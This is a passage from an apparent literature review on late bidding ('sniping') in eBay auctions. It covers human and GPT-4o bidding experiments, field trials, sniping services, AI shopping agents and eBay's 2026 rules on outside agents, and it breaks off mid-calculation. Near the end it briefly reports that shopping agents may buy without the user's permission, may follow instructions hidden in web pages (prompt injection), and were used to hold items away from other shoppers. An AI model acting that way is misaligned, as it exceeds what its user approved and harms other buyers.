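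The collusion among adaptive programs also depended on their values being nearly identical. All fell between 999,500 and 1,000,500, so competing openly left the winner with almost no profit. When Duffy and Ünver lowered the values to between 500 and 1,500, only about 2% of programs bid late under either rule. Real buyers seldom agree so closely on what something is worth or meet the same rival 20 times in a row.

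### Language models in an eBay-style auction

Language models differ from these programs because they are trained on a great deal of text about people, probably including how people bid on eBay. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared five models with published human results in seven kinds of laboratory auction. They then ran an eBay-style auction under both closing rules, but with only one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

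Three copies of GPT-4o competed in each auction, with values drawn at random between $0 and $99. Each auction lasted ten periods, which the prompt called days. On each of the first nine days, the bidders took turns in a random order, saw the current price and either raised their maximum or held. On the last day they all decided at once, so nobody could respond. Late bids could not get lost, so the hard-close version is closest to the safe condition in the human experiment.

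The prompt told the model that it was taking part in an eBay auction and explained proxy bidding. It gave the model its value, asked it to write a plan of at most 50 words before each decision, and mentioned that bidders could bid at any time, "even on the final day". The soft-close version added a paragraph explaining that a new maximum on the last day would extend the auction by a day. (In the simulation itself, a last-day bid extended the auction only if it changed the leader.)

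Shah and colleagues recorded when the eventual winner last raised its maximum. Under the hard close, this happened on the last scheduled day in 19 of 30 auctions (63%). Under the soft close, it happened on that day in 2 of 30 (7%), and during an extension in one more. The median time of the last raise was the last day under the hard close and midway between days five and six under the soft close. The percentages are rough because there were so few auctions (the 95% confidence intervals are about 46% to 78% and 2% to 21%), but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

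These figures count auctions by when the winner last raised their bid, while the 80% and 10% for people count bidders who bid late, so only the direction of the effect can be compared. It is the same for both. People began with the same amount of late bidding under every rule, and differences between the rules emerged over 18 rounds, whereas GPT-4o responded to the rule in single auctions, with no earlier rounds to learn from. When Shah and colleagues gave GPT-4o feedback over 15 rounds of sealed-bid auctions, its errors did not shrink.

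In other auctions, the models often erred in a different direction from people. In a human experiment with sealed second-price auctions, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value. When GPT-4o's bid differed from its value by more than 2%, the bid was too low 81% of the time. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash resembled people mainly in which auctions they found harder. Like people, they made larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and smaller errors when the price rose step by step. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend using such models to predict which of two auction designs people will find harder, but not the size or direction of people's errors.

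Language models' limited resemblance to human bidders does not extend to every market. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers. Prices converged to the competitive level less well than in the same markets with people.

### Newer models

The evidence that a language model snipes under a hard close comes from 60 auctions with a model released in 2024. No study appears to have repeated the comparison of closing rules on newer models.

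Newer models behave differently in simpler auctions. In sealed second-price auctions, bids from GPT-5-mini, the most recent model in Shah and colleagues' comparison, deviated from its true value by only 0.2% on average, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o. In auctions where the price rose step by step and bidders had to decide at each step whether to stay in, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy but never completed the procedure, so the researchers had no bids to record. Such a bidder is well suited to proxy bidding, which requires only a price limit.

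A replication with copies of one strong model might find little sniping, because if all three bidders enter their full values early, none gains by waiting when late bids always arrive. The result would look like a failure to understand the closing rule, although the model would have had no reason to bid late. A fairer test would put the model against a programmed incremental bidder, as Duffy and Ünver did with their adaptive programs.

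### Reasoning about the rules or repeating what others wrote

GPT-4o may have worked out from the rules that waiting to bid is an advantage under a hard close, or it may have recognized eBay and repeated what people have written about sniping there. The distinction matters for anyone who lets such a model bid, because most of what has been written about eBay assumes a hard close, while eBay now extends auctions in some categories after a late bid. A model that relied on those accounts would keep sniping in those categories.

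The data rule out only the simplest kind of recall, in which a model associates eBay with sniping. Both prompts named eBay, so such a model would have bid late in both. But well-known articles also describe Amazon's soft close and the early bidding there, and a model that had learned both patterns would have produced exactly the results that Shah and colleagues found.

GPT-4o's response to payment rules gives some reason to doubt that it reasoned its way to bidding late. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) analyzed thousands of short plans that GPT-4o wrote before bidding in sealed first-, second- and third-price auctions. In theory, a bidder should bid above her value in a third-price auction. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price, 68% of second-price and 60% of third-price cases, and its bids averaged 82%, 88% and 88% of value. A model that barely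 reacts to what the winner pays seems unlikely to have deduced the subtler advantage of bidding late. It could still have understood the simpler point that nobody can respond to a bid on the last day.

Asking a model for its reasons does not reliably show why it bids as it does. Zhu and colleagues added a short note to the prompt for four older models, including GPT-4o, explaining that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay. The models' average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans they wrote repeated the idea. Another prompt asked the models to consider the worst case for each bid. They then wrote about worst cases far more often, but their bids did not detectably improve.

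Newer models explain why bidding one's true value is safe much more often than older ones do. Zhu and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it found such an explanation in 45% of plans by GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 2.7% of the older models' plans. But the explanation is standard in auction textbooks, so a model could be reciting it.

Researchers have argued over the same problem in experiments where language models came to share a convention by playing a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that the result would look the same if the models were matching the payoffs to what they had read about such games.

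*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that most published work on the original study's game involves large populations, while the models tested in that study assumed they were facing a single opponent. But it concedes that recall might well spoil tests of the ultimatum game, a well-known bargaining experiment, because most models asked about that game had said they based their choices on the existing literature.

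The problem is probably getting worse. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) audited 576 simulations of social behavior by giving six recent models the instructions from each simulation and asking what it was for. They answered correctly in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for earlier models in a smaller pilot. In the simulations of markets and prices, at least half of the models recognized the purpose about 63% of the time. A model that recognizes an experiment can still reason about it instead of copying the published result, just as an economist who has read about sniping can still reason about a new auction. But a familiar result from a familiar set-up is weak evidence of reasoning.

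### A test that could decide it

A better test would use rules for which published accounts of eBay suggest the wrong strategy. An experimenter could remove eBay's name and extend the auction after a late bid, but let only new bidders bid during the extension. If there are no new bidders, nobody can respond to the late bid, so the incentives are the same as in an auction with a hard close. A model that associates extensions with early bidding would bid early, while one that reasons from the actual rules would wait.

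Numbers can make the test sharper. Suppose a model's value is v, the opening bid is m and the increment is s. The experimenter tells the model that its only rival is an incremental bidder who will stop at L, which is below v, and that a last-moment bid arrives with probability p. Under a hard close, the model should wait if

p(v − m − s) > v − L − s.

The left side is the expected gain from a late bid, and the right side is the gain from bidding early and winning after a bidding war. With a value of $80, an opening bid of $5 and an increment of $1, waiting is better against a rival who stops at $40 only if more than 53% of late bids arrive. Against a rival who stops at $70, waiting is better if more than 12% arrive. If the experimenter sets the arrival rate at 30%, the model should therefore bid early against the first rival and late against the second.

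A model following general advice about sniping would have no reason to change its timing between those two auctions. The experimenter could vary the value, the rival's limit and the arrival rate over a few hundred auctions and check whether the model switches near the right point each time. Running the same auctions with human bidders would show whether people can make the switch at all, since they needed many rounds to learn the basic pattern.

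## Field trials and panel data: whether stepping in pays and who bears the cost

Dana, the radio buyer in the theory section, expected to gain $80.10 by waiting until the last moment against an incremental bidder, and nothing by bidding early. Researchers can't tell from bid records whether real bidders gain anything like that, because they don't know what an item was worth to the bidders. Two research teams got around this by bidding on eBay themselves, with limits fixed in advance.

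### The same bid, early or late

Gray and Reiley (2004), in *Measuring the Benefits to Sniping on eBay*, found 70 pairs of identical items, each pair from the same seller with the same shipping cost and auction length, and bid the same amount on both items. They placed one bid several days before the close and had sniping software place the other ten seconds before it. The items were mostly video games, along with DVDs, toy cars and coin sets. The bids matched Walmart's price or a collectors' price guide and were high enough to win nearly every auction.

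Eleven of the 70 pairs dropped out because eBay removed five on suspicion of piracy and a rival outbid the researchers at least once in the other six. In the remaining 59, the late bid won at a price 2.54% lower on average, a saving of about 50 cents. The 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of 9.25% to an extra cost of 4.17%, so bidding late could save money, cost money or make no difference. Prices within pairs varied so much that a trial would need roughly 800 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 2.5%.

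The design also leaves out one way sniping can benefit buyers. Someone who bids far above the going price will nearly always win, so waiting can only lower the price she pays. But waiting may help a buyer whose limit is closer to the going price win an item she would otherwise have lost.

For *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets* (2006), Ely and Hossain bid in 566 eBay auctions for new DVDs of 20 popular films in August and September 2004. They took the auctions in order of listing and alternated between placing a single bid on the first day (294 auctions) and placing one in the last five seconds (272 auctions). They set limits that they expected to win 90%, 60%, 40% or 20% of the time. They counted their gain as the limit minus the total price if they won, and as zero if they lost.

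| | Early bid | Late bid |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions won | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| Average gain per auction | $1.25 | $1.41 |
| Average number of rival bidders | 2.48 | 3.90 |

After adjusting for differences between the auctions, such as the opening price and shipping cost, Ely and Hossain estimate that bidding late raised the chance of winning by 9 to 13 percentage points. It raised the average gain by 16 to 18 cents, a little over 1% of their average limit of $14.05. That increase is statistically significant only when the analysis accounts for similarities among auctions in the same run of the trial, and two runs are too few for this kind of correction to be reliable.

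Even if the 18 cents is real, it is a poor return on an evening spent waiting to bid. Ely and Hossain avoided the wait by paying a sniping service, but their estimate doesn't deduct its fee.

### Why the gain is so small

Dana's $80.10 depended on having a single rival whose software held a bid of only $10. Suppose Hal is also bidding on the radio and has entered his full limit of $90. The incremental bidder, who would go up to $110, now has to bid $91 to take the lead from Hal. Dana's late bid of $100 then wins at $92 instead of $11. It has a 90% chance of arriving, so it is worth 0.9 × $8 = $7.20 to her, which means that one rival who follows eBay's advice has reduced her gain from sniping by more than 90%.

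If the incremental bidder's limit is only $60, Hal's bid sets the price, so Dana pays $91 whether she bids early or late. Waiting only adds the risk that her bid won't arrive.

Bidders on eBay can also switch to another auction. Many copies of the same DVD were on sale at once, and an early bid seems to have driven some buyers away. The table overstates this effect, because an early bid also raises the displayed price and shuts out people with low limits. Ely and Hossain prove that auctions with an early bid would have fewer rivals even in a setting where sniping gains nothing, with a single auction and everyone bidding their full value.

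Ely and Hossain therefore also counted everyone who had bid before the final minute, including themselves when they had bid early. By this count, the auctions where they had bid early had about 0.3 fewer bidders, even though they had added one themselves. In auctions where nobody else bid, they gained an average of $3.63 when they had bid early and $2.71 when they had bid late. The winner of such an auction pays the opening price, so the difference also suggests that early bids kept rivals away from some of the cheaper listings.

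But early bids also provoked incremental bidders into bidding more. The highest rival bid was more than a dollar lower when Ely and Hossain sniped. The two effects roughly canceled out, and Ely and Hossain think this is because bidders would switch to whichever strategy paid better.

A buyer of a rare coin can't easily switch to another auction, so an early bid may do less to discourage rivals and sniping may pay more. Neither trial tested goods like that. (Gray and Reiley's coin sets came in identical pairs.)

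Ordinary bid records make sniping look much more profitable. Hu and Bolivar (2008), in *Online Auctions Efficiency*, analyzed 855,420 eBay auctions that ended in one week of July 2007. Last-minute bids won 51.7% of the time, compared with 21.8% for all bids. But other bidders have days to beat an early bid, and this comparison counts each small raise by an incremental bidder as a separate attempt. When Ely and Hossain used the same limits early and late, winning rates differed by only five percentage points before adjustment.

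Hu and Bolivar also compared winners' maximums with the prices they paid. The median gap was about 35% for purchases through sniping services and 15% overall. This difference may overstate the advantage of sniping, because an incremental bidder can win without ever entering her full limit, in which case her gap is smaller than her real gain. Hu and Bolivar also found more use of sniping services in categories with rare goods, where the gap tends to be large anyway.

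### Holding back part of the limit

Bidders can also depart from eBay's advice by entering less than an item is worth to them. The bid increment gives them a small reason to do so, because a winner who is less than one increment ahead pays her own maximum, which is more likely when increments are larger.

*Effects of Minimum Bid Increments in Internet Auctions* (Tukiainen, 2013) tested whether people respond to this incentive. Tukiainen used the Finnish site Huuto.net, which let sellers choose the increment and, like eBay, advised buyers to enter their true value once. He sold 144 department-store gift cards, half worth €15 and half worth €50. The increments were 1, 33 or 50 cents for the €15 cards and 1 cent, 66 cents or €1 for the €50 cards. Each week he auctioned 12 cards of the same value at once, four at each increment.

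The site kept maximums secret, so Tukiainen worked out the runner-up's maximum from the price. For example, if a card sold for €45 and the final rise was a full €1 increment, the runner-up must have entered €44. Cards of the same value were identical, so if everyone had entered the most they were willing to pay, these amounts should have followed the same pattern at every increment.

Bids were lower with the highest increment than with the lowest (p = 0.0096, or 0.0008 after adjusting for the week and the winner). In a secondary analysis with the same adjustments, the difference was about 1% of the card's face value, or 50 cents on a €50 card. The middle increment had no clear effect on bids, but it benefited sellers by raising prices by about 0.8% of face value compared with the 1-cent increment.

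If bidders were holding back, they were responding to a rare event. The top two maximums were close enough for the winner to pay her own maximum in only 2% of the auctions.

Only 13 people took part in the experiment, and one of them won about half the cards, although the main result held when Tukiainen left out that person's wins. Larger increments also cause the site to reject more bids, as Rogers and colleagues showed, so the recorded runner-up may value the card less than someone whose bid was rejected. This would reduce the amounts Tukiainen calculated even if everyone were honest, and he did observe fewer bidders at larger increments. The experiment is therefore only suggestive evidence that a pricing rule can change what people tell their own software.

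### Sellers and beginners

Sellers pay for part of what a bidder gains by sniping, or bidding just before an auction closes. Final prices were 31 to 40 cents lower in the auctions where Ely and Hossain bid late, about twice what they gained themselves. The trial can't show who got the rest of that money, because we don't know how much the items were worth to the other bidders.

An incremental bidder may also lose an item at a price she was willing to beat. In *Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2015) used eBay's internal data to ask whether losing this way drives beginners away. They found that up to 30% of bidders bid more than once in an auction and that 4.4% bid at least five times. In an earlier version, Backus and colleagues note that the 30% figure includes ordinary revisions as well as replies to rivals.

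The main comparison covers 458,168 people who bid on eBay for the first time between October 2009 and October 2011, led with a minute to go and then lost. Some lost the lead in the last three seconds, too late to bid again, and others lost it earlier in that minute. Because both groups lost, the disappointment of losing can't by itself explain a difference between them.

About 49% of first-time bidders who lost after leading with five minutes left did not bid in another eBay auction within a year. In the main comparison, the share was 3.3 percentage points higher among those who had been sniped. The estimate ranged from about 1 to 5 points, depending on which differences between auctions the researchers adjusted for.

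These figures could be too low, because sniping is more common in auctions with few bidders, and buyers who like such auctions may be more likely to return anyway. Backus and colleagues therefore compared new bidders in auctions that closed at midnight on the West Coast with those in auctions that closed at midnight on the East Coast. Few people are bidding by hand at midnight in California, when it is 3 a.m. in New York, but Californians are still up at midnight in New York. A new bidder who was leading shortly before a midnight close had almost a 15% chance of being sniped on the West Coast, compared with about 8% on the East Coast. If the two groups are otherwise equally likely to return, any difference in their return rates must come from sniping.

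This method gave a much larger estimated effect, between 15 and 38 points. Backus and colleagues emphasize the estimate from their most restricted sample, about 18 points.

We have good reason to doubt the larger figures. The number of people awake affects both how often beginners are sniped and how high the price goes, and the price could also influence whether beginners return. The 18-point estimate also comes from listings by eBay's high-volume "power sellers", and for those listings the simpler analysis suggests that sniped beginners were slightly more likely to return.

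The effect also disappears in the simpler analysis when sniping is defined as losing the lead in the last six seconds instead of the last three. Backus and colleagues conclude that beginners mind being sniped only when they have no time to respond. But hardly anyone could notice a rival's bid, type a new maximum and confirm it in five seconds either.

An effect of 1 to 5 points is therefore easier to believe than one of 18. Even the larger effect would mean a modest loss of bidders. Over the two years, snipers took the lead from roughly 50,000 people who were within five minutes of winning their first auction. If 18% of them stopped bidding because of it, that would be about 9,000 people, or 0.4% of the 2.2 million first-time bidders who lost. This doesn't count people who were sniped in later auctions.

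### The move to fixed prices

eBay's auctions lost far more business to fixed prices. Einav, Farronato and colleagues (2016), in *Auctions versus Posted Prices in Online Markets*, found that the fixed-price share of sales by value rose from 21.1% in 2005 to 51.6% in 2009, leaving out formats that mix the two. Most of the increase, 25.7 of the 30.5 percentage points, happened within the same types of seller and product. The arrival of professional sellers and a shift toward standard goods therefore explain only a small part of it.

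To find out what had changed, Einav and colleagues looked at cases where one seller had offered the same item both at auction and at a fixed price. In 2003, the items sold for 4.7% less at auction. By 2009 the gap was 16.5%. In 2009, buyers who made more than 100 purchases a year got an average discount of 20% at auction, compared with 12% for those who made fewer than five.

The study considers two main explanations, that buyers may have come to find auctions more of a nuisance or that they may have had better offers elsewhere. To measure the nuisance, Einav and colleagues compared the opening price of an auction with the fixed price that gave the same chance of a sale. If an item sold equally often at an opening price of $84 and a fixed price of $100, avoiding the auction would be worth $16 to buyers. The average gap rose from 7.6% of an item's usual price in 2003 to 16.3% in 2009.

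Better offers elsewhere reduced what buyers would pay by more, about 14% of the usual price. But they did so for both auctions and fixed-price sales, so they gave sellers less reason to switch. The researchers calculated that the growing nuisance of auctions did more than three times as much as better offers elsewhere to make fixed prices attractive, or just under twice as much using sale rates from 2009. For standard goods such as phones and DVDs, the two mattered about equally.

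Einav and colleagues suggest that buyers came to value convenience more and that bidding became less fun once people had other online entertainment. Some of the 15 eBay sellers they surveyed said customers no longer wanted to wait for an auction to end. Even with proxy bidding, buyers must wait days without knowing whether they will win.

The study did not examine late bidding, but annoyance with snipers could be part of the nuisance it measured, which includes anything that makes people pay less at auction. Sniping may also have become more common. Backus and colleagues report that over 30% of auctions received a bid in the last ten seconds, compared with 12% in Roth and Ockenfels's 1999–2000 eBay sample, though that sample covered only computers and antiques. But a rise in sniping doesn't show that it caused the move to fixed prices, and the estimated loss of beginners looks too small to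 explain a shift of 30 percentage points. eBay's adoption of a soft close in 2026 offers a test. If sniping was an important cause, auctions should regain some of their share in the affected categories.

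## Bidding services and shopping agents: who may act for the buyer

eBay's proxy starts bidding as soon as a buyer enters a maximum. Anyone who would rather wait until the last ten seconds has to be at the screen herself or get another program to do it. Outside companies were offering such programs by 2000. AI shopping agents now offer to take over more of the purchase, but some sites refuse to deal with them.

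### A second program on top of eBay's

Ockenfels and Roth describe some sniping tools that ran on the bidder's own computer and others that were web services bidders subscribed to. With either kind, the buyer delegates twice. The outside program submits her limit to eBay at the time she has chosen, and eBay's software then bids for her as usual. The only difference is that eBay holds her maximum for a few seconds instead of several days.

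Suppose Carol gives a sniping service a limit of $100 for the camera and asks it to bid ten seconds before the close. On Wednesday she finds the same model in a shop for $80 including postage. Postage on the auction camera is $12, so she should now bid no more than $68. If she had entered $100 on eBay herself, she generally couldn't lower it now. But the sniping service hasn't placed her bid yet, so if it accepts changes, she can cut her limit to $68 or cancel the bid.

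A sniping service therefore lets buyers back out, which eBay's one-way rule prevents. Lim and Shemesh's bike buyer, who waited in case more bikes came up for sale, could have scheduled her bid on the first day and cancelled it if another bike appeared.

The best-documented service is esnipe.com. Roth and Ockenfels report, from the company's own statistics, that it handled an average of more than 4,200 bids a day in 2000. That September, 4.5% of its late bids failed to get through, or about 190 a day at the year's average volume.

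People who sniped by hand probably missed more bids than a sniping service does. The median answers in Roth and Ockenfels's survey imply that they missed about 19% of planned late bids because the bid arrived too late or something else came up. A service can bid while the buyer is busy. This is a rough comparison of a company's records with the memories of about 70 people, but the gap is wide.

Even so, more than 90% of those late bidders never used sniping software. Many kept several browser windows open and set their computer clocks to eBay's time, chores that a program does well. Roth and Ockenfels don't explain why these bidders didn't use the software. Cost is unlikely to be the only reason, because esnipe began as a free service. Some people may not have wanted to let another company bid from their accounts, which a web service has to do. Others may have wanted to see the price with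 thirty seconds left before committing.

Some bidders also made last-moment decisions when esnipe itself was sold in the eBay auction described earlier. The auction ran for ten days, and nobody bid until the last day. The winner entered a first maximum with just over three minutes left and, seconds before the close, raised it by more than $10,000. Another bidder raised his by $5,100 in the final minute. Either could have given a program one limit and one time to bid, but both changed their limits when almost no time remained.

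### How the site created a market for other people's agents

Ockenfels and Roth used sniping services to argue that the design of a market and the design of the agents that trade in it depend on each other. eBay gave bidders an agent that would have been all they needed in a sealed second-price auction. But eBay's auctions had a visible price and a fixed end, so bidders had good reasons to bid late, which eBay's agent couldn't do for them. This, they wrote, "opened the door for third parties" to offer agents of their own.

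Amazon gave its bidders a similar agent, but its soft close left them little reason to wait. Most sniping tools were made for eBay, and many, including esnipe, appeared to work only there. The difference in closing rules may explain this, but eBay was also a far bigger market, so software companies would probably have started there anyway.

Agents also influence the market. If nearly everyone used a sniping service, bidders would have hardly any early bids to react to, and eBay's auctions would gradually become sealed-bid auctions. Ockenfels and Roth considered how eBay might respond. It could offer sniping itself, letting buyers submit last-minute bids in advance and counting them all together just after the close. None of these bids would get lost, and nobody would have time to respond to them.

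In the earlier radio examples, a late bid that was certain to arrive would be worth $89 to Dana against an incremental bidder, instead of $80.10. The seller's average price would barely change, rising from $10.90 to $11. If Dana and Gus both waited, she would lose her $8.10 average gain, which came entirely from failed bids, and the seller would get $100 instead of an average of $82.80. These examples suggest that sellers would gain from the option if bidders kept their habits. Sellers could lose if safer sniping persuaded more people to wait, because an early bid of $100 from Dana would have pushed an incremental bidder with a limit of $110 up to about $100.

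Ockenfels and Roth saw another reason for eBay and its sellers to hesitate. Bidders may offer more when they can see how much other people value an item, and in a sealed auction they can't. They mentioned changing the ending rule instead, which eBay began to do in 2026. Its 60-second extension removes much of a snipe's advantage against a rival who is still watching. A service can still let users lower a limit or cancel a bid, so demand for outside agents may shrink without disappearing.

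In some markets, the market's own software acts for every participant. Ockenfels and Roth cite the system that matches about 20,000 American doctors a year with their first jobs. Each applicant and employer submits a ranked list, which the software uses to make the matches. An outside program that submitted a doctor's list seconds before the deadline would be useless, because nobody is waiting to react to it.

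### Buying when the price falls

Most online shopping no longer involves auctions, and newer buying tools mainly deal with posted prices. One of Google's tools looks like a proxy bid at first. The buyer picks a product, down to its size and color, and names how much she wants to spend. When the price falls far enough, she may see a button labeled "Buy for me with GPay", and Google's software can then place the order on the shop's website.

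The button's name suggests more delegation than the tool provides. Srinivasan (2025), in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, promised when the feature launched that Google would always ask for permission before buying. Google's help page on price tracking describes the same procedure. When the price reaches the target, Google sends the buyer a notification and an email, and the purchase goes through only if she confirms it, along with the payment method and shipping address.

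Her approval then works rather like a maximum bid that lasts only as long as the checkout. Google explains on a separate help page that the software buys if the final price is no higher than the total she confirmed. Suppose Carol sets a target of $90 and a shop cuts the camera's price to $85 overnight. In the morning she confirms a total of $97 with postage. If the total has risen to $99 by the time the software reaches the checkout, the purchase fails and she pays nothing.

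The feature is available only in the United States, at selected shops that accept Google Pay, and doesn't support discount codes or loyalty rewards. A buyer who receives the wrong item has to take it up with the shop.

Asking again at the lower price is a safety check, and it also solves a pricing problem. In a second-price auction, Carol can safely enter what the camera is worth to her, because her maximum has almost no effect on what she pays. She can't safely do the same with an automatic purchase at a target price, because the target affects what she pays. Suppose the camera is worth $100 to her and the shop's price has just dropped to $95. There is a 50% chance that the price will fall to $75 next week and a 50% chance that the camera will sell out first.

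If she had told the software to buy at $100 or less, it would buy now and she would gain $5. If she had told it to buy at $75 or less, she would expect to gain 0.5 × $25 = $12.50. She should wait for the lower price if its chance is above 20%. To choose a good target, she has to forecast the shop's prices, just as a bidder in a first-price auction has to forecast her rivals' bids. The confirmation step lets her give her true limit of $100, hear about the $95 price and then decide whether to wait.

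### Agents that choose and pay

Google has since built tools that can do more. Its Agent Payments Protocol, a shared set of rules for payments by software, dates from September 2025. The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart* describes how the buyer sets limits in a mandate, a cryptographically signed digital contract that records what she authorized. A version of the protocol released in April 2026 added "Human Not Present" payments, which let an agent buy something like a limited-release concert ticket while the buyer is away.

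According to EMARKETER's *Google expands push into agentic shopping with Universal Cart*, shoppers can tell an agent which brands and products they want and what their budget is, and the agent completes the purchase only if it can meet every requirement. This is close to proxy bidding as eBay intended it, since the buyer decides in advance and the software carries out the decision later. But the problem with Carol's automatic target applies here too, because the agent may buy at the first acceptable price.

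Chain Store Age reported that Gemini Spark, a personal AI agent, would be the first of Google's own products to get the protocol. Google launched Spark in May 2026 and renamed it Tasks in October. On 17 November, Google made Tasks free in six countries and added the ability to make purchases (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*).

Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) relays an example from Google in which Gemini bought a user a USB-C charger. Gemini compared several, asked him about wattage and color, found a $10 discount code and paid through Google Pay. Users can set a hard spending cap in advance. The cap doesn't show whether they also approve each purchase, because a tool can have both safeguards.

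A spending cap is a much looser instruction than a maximum bid because it leaves much of the judgment about value to the agent. A buyer who enters a maximum bid of $30 for a charger on eBay has judged that this particular charger is worth up to $30 to her. If she instead gives a shopping agent a cap of $100, she has only ruled out spending more than that. The cap protects her from a large loss, but the agent could still buy a $60 charger when a $25 one would have done, which would cost her an extra $35.

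The tools described so far differ both in what they take over and in when they last need the buyer's agreement:

| Tool | What the buyer decides | What the software does | Last approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay's proxy | Value, limit and when to enter it | Places each bid | Entering the maximum |
| Sniping service | Value, limit and exact time to bid | Submits the maximum at that time | Setting the limit and time |
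| Google's price-triggered checkout | Value, target price and whether to buy | Watches the price and places the order | Confirming the order after the price falls |
| "Human Not Present" purchase | Product conditions and budget | Chooses the moment and pays | Setting the conditions |

Google's price-triggered checkout gives software less authority to buy than the eBay proxy of 1999 did. The eBay proxy could win an auction, and so buy the item, while the bidder was asleep, but Google's checkout only sends the user a message when the price falls.

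An agent can also go beyond what the user approved. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that software operating a phone's apps may complete a purchase without permission or put the wrong quantity in the cart. The software can also follow instructions hidden in a web page instead of the user's, an attack known as prompt injection. eBay's proxy has no comparable weakness because it takes in only bids, but an agent has to read more text from strangers as it handles more of the decision.

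### The missing numbers

There appear to be no published figures on how many people let an agent complete a purchase and how many use one only to search. Google says Tasks is rolling out to hundreds of millions of people, but that is the number who could use it. The Next Web cites a McKinsey forecast that purchases through agents could be a $5 trillion market by 2030. EMARKETER names limited consumer interest as a possible obstacle.

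Access to a shopping agent, like access to eBay's proxy, is a poor measure of use. Better measures would be the share of searches that lead to a purchase by the agent, the share of those purchases that the user approved individually, and how often users rejected the agent's proposals. Companies that run the agents could count all of these. A low share of purchases made without individual approval might not mean that users are reluctant to delegate, because many shops don't yet allow such purchases.

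### eBay's rule on outside agents

eBay changed its user agreement on 20 January 2026, and the new version took effect for existing users on 20 February. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, set the old and new wording side by side. The old agreement already barred robots, scrapers and "other automated means" from the site for any purpose without eBay's express permission. The new one adds examples of what this covers, namely buy-for-me agents, bots driven by large language models, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review".

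The clause covers all automated access, so an outside agent needs eBay's permission even if the buyer personally approves every order. News coverage has concentrated on the clause's last phrase, which makes it sound as though an agent is acceptable if a person checks the order. Read literally, the clause requires a sniping service to have permission too.

The clause doesn't define human review either. Someone who enters a maximum on eBay reviews the purchase once, in advance, and eBay's software may complete it days later without asking again. A shopper who signs a mandate for an agent does much the same. If advance approval is enough for eBay's own software, any reason to treat an outside agent differently has to be about who runs it, how it behaves on the site, or how likely it is to get the order wrong.

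eBay had already moved against agents in late 2025 through its robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which parts of a site they may use. Such a file works only if the visitor respects it, whereas a user agreement binds the people who send the agents. Modern Retail (2025) noted that the policy in eBay's file applies to automated agents in general. The file also blocks bots from companies that it names, including Perplexity, according to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*.

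In practice, eBay chooses which agents may act for its buyers. CX Network reported that the instructions for eBay's shopping-cart pages bar every automated agent except Google's shopping bot. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that ChatGPT is also exempt from the ban, because eBay had worked with its maker, OpenAI, on a trial of an agent called Operator.

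In November 2026, The Verge reported that eBay had begun to block some outside agents, including Meta's assistant Muse (summarized in Apetrei, 2026, *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*). One reader had used Muse only to search listings. For several weeks it had compiled a daily list of watches for sale, with prices, shipping details and notes on their condition. Then Muse could no longer retrieve the listings and returned a message that eBay had blocked it. As of 12 November, Muse's access to the site appeared inconsistent.

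That account describes no order placed without human review. The reader received a list and could decide for himself what to buy. eBay spokesperson Sybille St. Arromand later said that the restrictions were not a blanket ban. She said eBay permits AI search and some agent-assisted navigation but blocks unauthorized scraping, including the collection of data to train models, when it detects it. eBay did not explain why Muse had lost access, and Meta declined to comment.

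### Safety, control and the cost of searching

eBay told CX Network that its rules keep interactions "predictable and safe" and let it protect buyers and sellers and set limits on use. St. Arromand added that eBay was talking to possible partners about how outside agents could bring in new customers, while keeping the experience that buyers and sellers expect.

The safety argument has some merit. Shopping sites are designed for visitors who move at human speed, and an agent that moves faster can harm other users. In October 2026 The Verge found that a buyer could use Muse to keep items on hold at The RealReal, a site for secondhand designer goods, so that other shoppers couldn't buy them. The site updated its defenses against bots after the report. On an auction site, agents that placed and abandoned many bids could do similar harm.

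Accuracy matters too. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has complained that many shopping agents get prices, delivery times and stock information wrong, according to Modern Retail. A buyer who pays more than her agent quoted may well blame the shop.

Commentators have mostly questioned the motives behind such bans. PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* repeats an earlier judgment, made about Amazon, that companies are fighting over who controls the checkout. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, interpreted Amazon's September block of Muse as part of the same fight, although Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Fortune (2026) suggested that eBay may have banned agents because they could disrupt marketplaces like its own.

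Amazon's position is the easiest to criticize, because it blocks outside agents from its site, and has sued Perplexity over one, while its experimental Buy for Me feature buys goods from other retailers' sites. Morton reports complaints from small businesses that Amazon was using their product information without consent.

eBay's motive is harder to judge. It has an obvious financial interest in where buyers look, since some sellers pay it for a more prominent place in search results. An agent that read every listing and ranked them by total price could make that place worth less. But eBay could have the same interest and still be right about scraping. A fair way to tell would be to see whether eBay admits agents that meet published standards for speed, accuracy and use of data, or only those whose makers strike a deal with it. Shopify, which supplies software for online shops, has gone much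 further and opened a catalogue of a billion listings to shoppers' agents.

Keeping out agents that only search could also affect how people use eBay's own proxy. Ivy, the lamp buyer in the theory section, put off working out her own value because it would have cost her $5 worth of effort. If the cost is c dollars, her two best plans compare like this:

- investigate first, then enter the exact value: 24.25 − c
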